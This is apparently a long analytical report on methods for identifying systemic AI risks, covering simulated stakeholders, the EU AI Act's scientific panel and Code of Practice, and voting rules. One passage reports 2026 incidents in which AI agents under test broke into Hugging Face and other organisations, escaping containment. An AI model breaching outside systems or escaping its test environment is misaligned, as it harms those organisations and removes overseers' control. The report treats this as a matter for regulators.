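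An organiser should therefore not count five personas as five independent assessors. If their final answers are within half a point of each other, this is mostly because the same model produced them all. Using several models is better, although Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the differences between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

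### Simulated stakeholders in a network

Personas can help find new risks even if their probability estimates are inaccurate. Asking a model to answer as a parent, for example, is useful if it leads the model to mention a risk it would otherwise have left out. Zhou and colleagues built their brainstorming tool on this idea.

The tool starts with a few roles and finds more through the referral procedure described earlier. It links each role to the roles it recommended, then removes weak links and any loops so information flows in one direction. In the version that worked best, most links stay within clusters of related roles and a few connect different clusters, a structure called a small-world network. Each simulated stakeholder receives the risks named by the stakeholders directly before it in the network, then writes its own.

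The tool ranks the results partly by who named them. One ranking uses "betweenness", which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose three engineers are linked to each other, three clinicians are linked to each other, and a parent is linked to all six. If the direction of the links is ignored, the shortest path between any engineer and any clinician goes through the parent. There are nine such pairs, so the parent scores 9 and everyone else scores 0. If all three engineers name server overload and only the parent names lost friendships, lost friendships ranks above server overload.

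Ranking by number of links reverses this order. Server overload scores 9 because each engineer has three links, while lost friendships scores 6 because the parent has six. Betweenness can therefore rank a risk named by one assessor above a risk named by a majority, which is useful when few people are in a position to see a harm. But the links come from a language model's suggestions about who influences whom, so a high score is a reason to examine a risk but isn't evidence that the risk is real.

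To evaluate the tool, Zhou and colleagues used the 244 risks that 45 practitioners had listed in workshops on companion chatbots. Five specialists in AI ethics rated risks for novelty and for a combined score covering plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk was to chatbots. The table shows some of the results on a five-point scale, with the network versions ranked by betweenness:

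| Method | Combined score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one request | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Random network, roles found by referral | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, roles found by referral | 3.99 | 3.48 |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, finding more stakeholders seems to matter more than the shape of the network, which they emphasise. In a small-world network, referral raised novelty by 1.1 points over the five fixed roles. Replacing a random network with a small-world one added less than 0.3 points.

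The novelty scores also have a serious limitation. The researchers evaluated only the 108 practitioner risks that matched something the systems had produced. A risk that the simulation named but no practitioner had thought of could not improve the simulation's score, even though finding such risks is the main reason to build the tool. "Novel" here means that raters found a risk less obvious than others, not that the tool discovered it. For example, the simulated parent's warning about unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot received the highest possible novelty rating, although the practitioners had already listed social alienation caused by over-reliance.

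The second evaluation tested whether the tool's output helps people. Zhou and colleagues gave each of the 11 teams of young chatbot users described earlier either the tool's list of risks or an equally long list from practitioners. The teams then used the Futures Wheel to work through three levels of consequences. They had 40 members in total, mostly from non-Western backgrounds.

Teams with the tool's list named 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, but the teams with the tool's list named more at the second level (8.7 against 5.2) and the third (7.2 against 5.2). They also named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms.

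This is encouraging for systemic risks, which often appear only after several steps. But the researchers counted and categorised the teams' risks without rating their quality, and they published no significance tests for the 11 teams. The tool's list also consisted mostly of clear sentences about what the chatbot might do, while the practitioners' list included fragments such as "Possibilities of scams". Some of the difference in results may therefore be due to better writing. A fairer test would put both lists into the same style and add teams that start with no list.

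### Repeated runs and shared gaps

A related experiment shows how repeated runs of a model can make a list of risks look complete. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) gave six simulated participants different attitudes to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and had them work through the Futures Wheel. The team ran the procedure 30 times for each of four products, including a companion chatbot and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. They also held sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople.

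The simulated participants produced many systemic consequences. The experts named fewer risks, and these were typically less systemic, though raters judged them more likely. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns. These findings fit Fröhling and colleagues' conclusion that people should use models to widen the search for risks and then judge the results themselves.

The number of distinct outcomes stopped growing after about 20 runs. Fröhling and colleagues take this as a sign that 30 runs were enough, which is reasonable if the aim is to collect what this model will produce, but it doesn't show that few risks remain. When they compared three models, all three left out environmental harm almost entirely, so more runs or a switch to either of the other models would have helped little. An assessor who knows how much electricity a data centre uses could quickly have added the missing risk.

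### Conflicts between simulated stakeholders

Simulated stakeholders can also show where real ones might disagree. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, studied three imaginary systems, one that detects fraud, one that helps decide whether a patient needs surgery, and one that drives a car. A language model listed nine stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The researchers described each system from each stakeholder's position in several wordings and used IBM software to predict which risks from a standard list applied.

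They kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared under every wording that produced any risks at all. They counted a conflict whenever a risk applied to at least one stakeholder but not to all of them. The results were as follows:

| System | Stakeholders | Candidate risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |
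| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |

These figures depend heavily on the strict consistency rule, which turned the majority of candidate risks into "not a risk" for most stakeholders. A risk can get this label because just one of several wordings failed to produce it, which is a poor reason to drop it from a first list. Yadav and colleagues chose the rule to exclude results that depend on the wording, and say others could relax it.

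The rule can also create conflicts where none exist. Suppose the software names a certain risk 90 per cent of the time, whoever the stakeholder is. With six wordings, the probability that it names the risk under all six is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. The chance that eight stakeholders all receive the same label is then less than 1 per cent (0.53⁸ + 0.47⁸), so the method would almost certainly report a conflict even though the software treated the stakeholders identically. This calculation assumes that the results for each wording are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. The researchers could measure the problem by entering the same stakeholder eight times and counting the conflicts, but they report no such test.

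Yadav and colleagues also chose to leave out one of the original nine stakeholders in the fraud case, because the software predicted no risks for it. If they had kept it as a stakeholder to whom no risk applied, any risk that applied to all of the other eight would have counted as a conflict.

The explanations may be more useful than the counts. For each stakeholder and risk, the system writes a rule that gives the reasons for its label and the considerations against it. It then looks for pairs in which one stakeholder's reason is another's counter-consideration. For example, one stakeholder might see no risk as long as a human reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite human review. An organiser could ask real surgeons and patients about that point. None took part in the study, so it is unknown whether they would disagree in the same way.

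### Do simulated stakeholders displace real ones?

The main objection to these tools is that companies will use simulated people to avoid consulting real ones. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 papers, reports and products that explored replacing human participants with AI in research and development. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned greater demographic diversity, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm.

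Part of the objection concerns accuracy. Agnew and colleagues point to evidence that language models reproduce the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people most easily, and have trouble with those of older, religious or widowed people. An 80-year-old widower missing from a chatbot workshop is therefore among the people a model is least able to replace. *SimBench* (2025) found that even leading models have limited ability to simulate human behaviour, and warns against relying on them where errors could cause harm. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated customers could be unreliable substitutes for real ones in tests of customer-service agents, with errors that differed between demographic groups. Neither paper tested risk identification, so they support the objection only indirectly.

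Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people with models would be wrong even if better models solved these problems. They think participation should give people power over a decision as well as collect their opinions. A real user can refuse to answer, withdraw, demand a change or go to a journalist, while a simulated user does none of this unless the developer allows it. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) adds that institutions may prefer simulation because real participants are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist.

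This argument is strongest when a company uses the results to justify a decision. If the chatbot's maker reports that "users" accepted the risk of lost friendships, but a language model played those users, the company is claiming consent that nobody gave. The argument is weaker against private brainstorming, where the alternative is often a few engineers starting from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues reply that their tool prepares for participation and must not replace it. They say organisers should run it before a human workshop, and nobody should submit its output to auditors or regulators as stakeholder evidence. For example, if a simulated mental-health advocate names several severe risks, the organiser has a reason to spend money on recruiting real advocates. The rule is sensible, but a company that wants to save money can download the method and ignore the warning.

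In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers practised interviews on participants simulated by a language model. This helped them notice gaps in their questions and reconsider whom to interview, but they worried that it could hide weak questions and that themes generated by the model could influence how they interpreted real answers. Preparation could also influence what assessors say in a risk workshop, where they tend to repeat risks from a starter list.

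The chatbot's maker can avoid most of this by collecting people's own lists before showing them the model's. The maker can use the referral step earlier, because that step only suggests whom to invite. If the model suggests inviting parents, the maker can recruit real parents and ask them.

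## How official bodies declare a systemic risk

The maker of the companion chatbot can choose how many people to ask and how much agreement it wants before it acts, but a public body usually has to follow a rule that legislators wrote in advance. These rules differ in who decides, how many votes a decision requires and what happens next. All three affect whether the body is more likely to miss a real risk or raise a false alarm.

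### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The AI Act lets a panel of scientists send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve for two years and may not work for an AI provider. All 60 places have been filled since 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members are academics. A separate Advisory Forum represents industry and civil society but cannot issue alerts.

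The panel can issue an alert on two grounds. It may have reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", in the words of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, or that a model belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An alert on the second ground doesn't need to name a particular harm.

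An alert goes through five steps:

1. Members start to prepare it. They can do so at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They gather evidence. If three members ask, the chair may have a hearing with stakeholders organised. For the panel's other tasks, a third of the members can also authorise a request for a company's documents, which the AI Office may refuse.
3. They write the alert. It must give a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel considers relevant.
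4. The panel votes. More than half of all members must support the alert, which means 31 when the panel is full.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to act or to close the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and finally require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which gives the company further duties.

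The panel can make the AI Office decide on an alert, but can't make it investigate. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office has to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the Regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. This omission is strange, because without reasons the panel has little idea what evidence was lacking.

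### What the majority rule does to an alert

An alert needs only modest evidence but many votes. Suppose that 12 of the 60 members know enough biology to see that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and all 12 support an alert. They still need the support of 19 of the other 48. To request documents, they would need only 8 of the others. It makes sense that questioning a company requires less support than raising an alarm about its model.

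The rule also counts members who don't vote. If 25 members support an alert, 5 oppose it and 30 never answer, the alert fails, even though five-sixths of those who voted supported it. The panel's rules of procedure, which must cover voting by "silence procedure", could reverse this result. Under that procedure, a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. If silence counted as consent, the alert would have 55 supporters. The Regulation doesn't expressly exclude this method for alerts.

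The panel's members adopt its rules of procedure by simple majority, with the secretariat's agreement, and the rules must be public. However, the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations of confidentiality and commitment but not to any rules of procedure. It is therefore unclear whether an abstention on an alert always counts as a vote against. Without a silence procedure, which would treat a member's failure to respond as agreement, the voting rule makes the panel more likely to miss risks, especially those that only a few specialists understand. Such a procedure could lead to more false alarms, though, because members who had not read an alert would help it to pass.

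### The panel's first six months

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions a briefing by the panel's chair but no alert. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, does not mention one either. But the public might not hear of an alert, because the Regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish most opinions and recommendations but does not expressly mention alerts.

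The Commission once expected to depend more heavily on alerts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that it would rely on them until it gained its full investigative powers in August 2026. But it appointed the panel only two months before gaining those powers.

The panel has still influenced enforcement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to both companies. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

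None of this required 31 votes, because the AI Office can send such requests on its own initiative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first of them to 29 August, less than a month after the Office's powers began. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that the majority rule has blocked one. The members may have found it easier to suggest questions to officials who were already investigating.

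Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, as in these same incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. An alert about an unreleased model might therefore fail on legal grounds even if all 60 members voted for it.

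### How AI companies identify risks under the Code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice leaves most of the work of identifying systemic risks to the companies that build the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, though it must still comply with the AI Act.

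The safety chapter specifies four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Companies must also search for other systemic risks. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's page, a company first lists the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It starts from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which include fundamental rights. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, decides which risks are systemic, and writes scenarios of how those could lead to harm.

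The company must consider outside information when it compiles the list, including research, incident databases, forecasts, and incidents and near misses with similar models. It must also consider anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has published or sent to the company. The panel could therefore bring a risk to every signatory's attention by publishing an opinion, whereas an alert would normally concern one model. The companies would have to consider the opinion but could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

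Nobody votes on the final list, and the Code sets no minimum number of assessors. If the companion chatbot runs on one of these advanced models, the model's provider could read every complaint about lost friendships and still conclude that the model's advanced capabilities do not cause the harm.

The requirements are also stricter later for the four specified risks. For each, the company must define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, it may choose different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This exception is reasonable for a harm like loneliness, which depends on users' lives as well as on the model's abilities, but it gives the company more freedom to decide that the risk is acceptable.

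Independent evaluators check some of this work. Before release, a company must have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed or the company cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search. After release, it must normally give an adequate number of evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
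- the version with the fewest safeguards
- the models' written reasoning, where it exists

The company chooses the evaluators by published criteria. It may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it can delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

These protections help when a company underestimates a risk on its list, but they help less when the list omits a risk, because the company gives outsiders this access to examine the systemic risks it has identified. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. But outsiders who test a model for a few weeks would be unlikely to notice if its users had stopped seeing their friends.

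The Code thus allows false alarms for the four specified risks, since a company must assess them even if it thinks them unlikely. For other risks, misses are more likely than false alarms, because the company decides whether to add each risk and every addition burdens it. The AI Office can partly correct this because it receives a report on each model before release, in which the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable.

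### Who wrote the Code, and the dispute over its list

The Commission opened the drafting in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities. They could join four working groups and comment on three drafts, which the groups' independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote. Participants never voted on which risks to include, so their number is little evidence of how many agreed with the result. The Commission and the AI Board assessed the finished Code as adequate in August 2025.

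Access to the drafters was also uneven. The chairs held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave the companies more influence than civil society had. The companies could reply that they would have to follow the Code and knew best which tests were feasible.

The sharpest dispute concerned discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that making companies' assessment of such risks voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the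 process because it thought the draft neglected the public's access to reliable information.

The case for the short list is mainly legal. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination arguably isn't, because a simple program that sorts job applications can also discriminate. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they faced "challenging legal constraints" and difficult trade-offs. Technology companies also objected to duties they thought went beyond the Act.

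Both sides could cite the law, since the explanatory part of the Act mentions discrimination as an example of a systemic risk, while the definition suggests it isn't one. The final Code is a compromise. Companies don't have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in every case, but they can no longer ignore fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. I think the critics were right to want companies to be required to look, because a company can hardly know that a harm is unrelated to advanced capabilities until it has examined that harm. Requiring companies to treat every such harm as systemic would have been harder to defend.

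### How other bodies decide

Other official procedures give the decision to different people and require different majorities:

| Procedure | Who decides | Majority | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act | Each very large platform or search engine | No vote | The company must reduce the risk |
| Warning from the European Systemic Risk Board | General Board, mostly central bank governors | More than half of the voting members present | The recipient has no duty to act |
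| Recommendation from the same board | General Board | Two-thirds of votes cast | The recipient must act or explain why it does not |
| Designation by the US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Ten voting members | Two-thirds of members in office, including the Treasury Secretary | The Federal Reserve supervises the company |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers | No vote | Governments may use the findings |

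The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess systemic risks from their services, including risks to minors, elections, fundamental rights and mental health. Independent auditors check their compliance each year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. This approach is close to the Code's and has the same weakness, because the company that would pay for a remedy also writes the first list of risks.

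An overview of many companies' reports can reveal what a single company has left out. The European Board for Digital Services published the first such overview with the Commission in November 2025. Each member state has one vote on the Board, which decides by simple majority. By law, the overview must identify the "most prominent and recurrent" risks, using the companies' reports and other sources, and describe good ways to reduce them. It does not determine whether any company has broken the law.

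Recurrence is a sensible guide to common problems, but it has the same drawback as counting mentions on a merged list. If 15 platforms report fake accounts and one reports that a new feature encourages self-harm, fake accounts will look more important, though the other 14 platforms might just not have the feature. An overview could avoid this by separately listing severe risks that only one company or outside group has reported.

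### Voting on risks to the financial system

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the 2008 financial crisis, makes it easier to issue a private warning than a public one. If 36 voting members attend a meeting and all vote, 19 can adopt a warning, but publishing it takes 24, or two-thirds of the votes cast. A public warning about a bank could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, so a false alarm might cause the crisis it predicted. The board published a general warning about the whole EU financial system in September 2022.

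This arrangement could suit AI too. A private warning to a company does little harm if it is wrong, so it can require less agreement among assessors. But users cannot protect themselves from a risk that only the company knows about.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a large financial company other than a bank as a threat to the financial stability of the United States. With all ten voting members in office, it needs seven votes, including the Treasury Secretary's. The effect of such a rule is easiest to see with the error rates from the earlier example, in which each assessor independently flags a real risk with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.2. For ten assessors, the results are:

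| Votes needed | Real risks missed | False risks declared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 of 10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 10, including the chair | 49% | 0.06% |

The chair's veto raises the share of missed risks by 14 percentage points but prevents hardly any false alarms, since seven independent assessors would almost never support a false risk. Real members share evidence and political loyalties, so false alarms would be more common than in the table. The veto might prevent some of them, but it would also let one mistaken or reluctant secretary block any designation.

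The council's history shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which error a body has made. In 2014 it designated the insurer MetLife by nine votes to one, and the one vote against came from the member whom the law requires to be an insurance expert. A federal court overturned the designation in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious difficulty. By the end of 2018, none of the four companies the council had designated on these grounds remained under the special supervision.

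At least one of the four designations may have reduced a real risk, though all four could have been false alarms. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, sold most of its lending business after its designation, and the council then released it because it had become much less important to the financial system. If a designation leads a company to become less dangerous, it has probably worked, even if the predicted disaster never happens.

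### Recording disagreement without a vote

The International AI Safety Report avoids the problem of a threshold because its writers decide on the text without voting and describe the main disagreements in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts. The first full edition, from January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be severe.

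This keeps a warning in view even if 31 of 60 colleagues would not support it. But "some experts" could mean 3 people or 50, and a government that prefers not to act can quote the group that finds a risk implausible. The writers could keep the descriptions and add numbers by asking each contributor for a private estimate and publishing the distribution with the contributors' reasons.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer United Nations body, issues more unified reports. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026) announced the findings of 40 experts on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. This is a useful way to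 report an uncertain risk, although a joint statement doesn't show how many members had doubts.

Governments should also be careful about treating these bodies' judgments as independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel and helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, another of the Code's drafters, is also on the EU panel. Their expertise is a good reason to invite them, but if all four bodies name loss of control as a serious risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four groups with different members and sources.

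## Risks that consensus procedures miss

On the EU's scientific panel, a few specialists who recognise a danger cannot issue an alert unless more than half of the panel agrees. Any procedure that requires agreement works well for risks that most assessors can judge, but tends to miss risks that only a few can.

### A warning from one specialist

Suppose nine assessors review the list of possible risks from the companion chatbot, and 10 per cent of the entries are real risks. One assessor is a psychiatrist who treats people with delusions, and one entry is that the app strengthens users' paranoid beliefs. She flags 80 per cent of the real risks of this kind and 2 per cent of the false ones. The other eight assessors know nothing about the subject and each flag 5 per cent of such entries, whether or not the risks are real.

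Only the psychiatrist flags the entry. Her flag is 40 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not (0.8 / 0.02), so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 40:9, a probability of 82 per cent. The other eight assessors' silence does not change these odds, because each had a 95 per cent chance of staying silent whether or not the risk was real. Yet a majority vote rejects the entry by eight to one. On these assumptions, a majority would accept only about 3 in every 10,000 real risks, because at least four of the generalists would almost always have to flag the entry by chance.

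The warning is useful only if the organiser knows who gave it:

| Who raised the only flag | Probability that the risk is real |
|---|---|
| The psychiatrist | 82% |
| One of the eight generalists | 2% |
| Unknown | 18.5% |

Assessors in a Delphi study should therefore stay anonymous to each other but not to the organiser, who needs a record of each person's field. The organiser can also add "I can't judge this" to the form. If the eight generalists choose that option, there is one vote in favour and none against.

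The 82 per cent depends heavily on how rarely the psychiatrist raises false alarms. If she flagged 10 per cent of false risks instead of 2 per cent, the probability would be 47 per cent, and at 30 per cent it would be 23 per cent. In practice, a specialist who worries about everything in her field is easy to mistake for one who notices real risks that her colleagues miss.

### Majority labels and lost judgments

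AI companies routinely pool judgments by majority vote. They pay annotators to label texts as harmful or harmless, then train models on the label that the majority chose. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a public collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts used for training.

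A model trained on the majority's labels matched a minority annotator on only 29 per cent of the disputed test posts. Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, but the figure rose only to 31 per cent. One reason, they suggest, may be that the second model lost the minority's view when it averaged its predictions at the end. An organiser who collects individual ratings but publishes only their mean can lose minority views in the same way.

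The annotators had marked the words that justified their labels, and in 58 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the marked words were the same. Most of the disagreements between "hate speech" and "offensive" therefore seem to come from different judgments of the same words rather than from carelessness. The data don't record who the annotators were, so the study shows that minority votes disappeared but not whether they came from a particular community.

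*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to showing that a group's judgment can be lost. It describes a method for learning which rules different groups of annotators seem to apply when they call something unsafe. Some groups considered certain texts harmful, but a model trained on the majority's labels would not learn to do so. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. However, the majority groups in the annotator study included women and people from Generation Z, so which groups are outvoted depends on whom the company hired.

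One remedy in the annotator study is to add the under-represented groups' own rules to those learned from the majority. Because the rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, this catches harms that were missed but also produces more warnings. It suits disputes that may have no correct answer, such as when an insult becomes hatred. The psychiatrist's claim about delusions, however, is either true or false, and giving every group its own rule would not help to settle it.

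### Harms that no single risk explains

In the Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks one at a time. Those 24 risks form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. An assessor who spent two minutes on each pair would need more than nine hours for the pairs alone.

When assessors rate risks only separately, nobody can work out from the ratings how likely two risks are to occur together or how much damage they would do. If two catastrophes each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are independent and 10 per cent if they always occur together. Two risks can also do more damage together than they would separately. The chatbot's assessors might rate both fraud and a leak of conversations as serious without considering that a criminal could use the leaked conversations to imitate each user's companion and ask for money.

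Saeri and colleagues describe one such combination when they discuss their results, although their experts did not rate it. Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage and gives companies a reason to press for weaker regulation, so the developers and governments that are supposed to control the risks could both become less effective at the same time. The experts rated competition and governance failure separately, and put the chance of catastrophe from each at between 14 and 17 per cent.

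Some harms arise from the interaction of AI systems rather than from any single system. Darius and colleagues developed two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare, and looked for harmful patterns in how AI agents might interact. In the grid scenario, they identified herding, in which trading agents all act alike, and tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without agreeing to. In the social welfare scenario, they identified implicit social scoring, a rating of people that emerges as agents interact.

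Suppose 100,000 homes each have an agent that charges a battery at 5 kilowatts when electricity is cheap. If the price drops and all the agents start charging in the same minute, this herding raises demand by 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. Every agent has done what its owner wanted, so an assessor who tests only one would find no fault.

Darius and colleagues invented their scenarios, so the scenarios can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is. The evidence for tacit collusion is better. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.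 A regulator who examined only one station's software could easily have missed this.

To capture how risks affect one another, Delphi's inventors Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s. Assessors estimate how much more or less likely one event becomes if another happens. With 24 risks this takes 552 questions, because each pair must be assessed in both directions. A leak may make fraud more likely, for example, without fraud making a leak more likely. A shorter version would ask assessors to name, for each risk, the three others that would make it worse, and then examine only the links they named. Some links may be known to only one specialist, so the organiser should keep those that only one person mentions.

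Wisakanto and colleagues recommend searching systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of starting from commonly cited hazards. This should reveal neglected risks, but they acknowledge that interactions between AI systems are hard to predict from studying each system alone. To study these interactions, simulating many agents together is probably a better use of money than another round of ratings.

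It is also unclear who is responsible for interactions. Saeri and colleagues mention disputes over values, such as whether the companies that supply computing power should be responsible for what other people's agents do with it.

### The ice missing from a sea-level forecast

A panel's joint statement can leave out a risk that every member knows about. For example, in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mostly on emissions. For this range, the IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003. It left out any acceleration because the published models could not simulate one reliably.

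Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this later that year in a *Science* article called "The Limits of Consensus". They argued that the drive for consensus often leads scientists to set aside the uncertainties they understand least, and that policymakers also need to hear about the extreme possibilities. The IPCC's previous report had given an upper limit of 88 centimetres for 2100. A reader who compared the two figures could conclude that the danger had shrunk, when the newer figure left out part of it.

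Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the scientific part of the IPCC's report, and four colleagues replied in 2008 that the report had discussed the uncertainty openly. Its summary did warn that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper limits, that larger values were possible, and that scientists understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

Both sides had a good point. The IPCC hid nothing, and inventing a number would have been worse than admitting ignorance. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs a height, and could take 59 centimetres from the table without seeing the warning in the text. Leaving a disputed quantity out of a total has the same effect as entering zero. If the chatbot's assessors agree that leaks will hurt 10,000 users, but their estimates for lost friendships range from none to a million, adding up only the agreed harms counts lost friendships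 as zero, the lowest estimate anyone gave.

The pressure to agree was one of several causes. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors for a 2012 study. They concluded that new research had made the authors less certain about West Antarctica, but that the selection of authors and the way the writing groups worked together also contributed.

In 2021 the IPCC handled the problem better. For very high emissions, it projected a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and separately said that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Planners can use the likely range for a car park and the higher figure for a nuclear power station. This shows that a panel can publish an extreme possibility without endorsing it as likely, though it doesn't prove that Oppenheimer and his colleagues were right about the ice.

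### Who is invited, who can come and who gains

An organiser can also miss a risk before anyone votes by inviting only people who have no reason to raise it. Some people who could raise it cannot afford to attend. For example, a policy adviser attends a two-day workshop on full salary, but a home carer who has seen an elderly client fall in love with a chatbot would lose two days' pay. The organiser can pay her, hold the session in the evening and cover the cost of a replacement carer.

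Taking part can also harm the assessors. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that hateful posts attack, but warn that reading such posts repeatedly causes psychological harm. At a minimum, they want proper pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. They also caution against treating a few recruits as spokespeople for their whole community.

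Financial interests can strongly affect what people conclude about a risk. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent). An organiser who counted the reviews would have found 39 that reached this conclusion, about three-quarters of them by authors with industry links.

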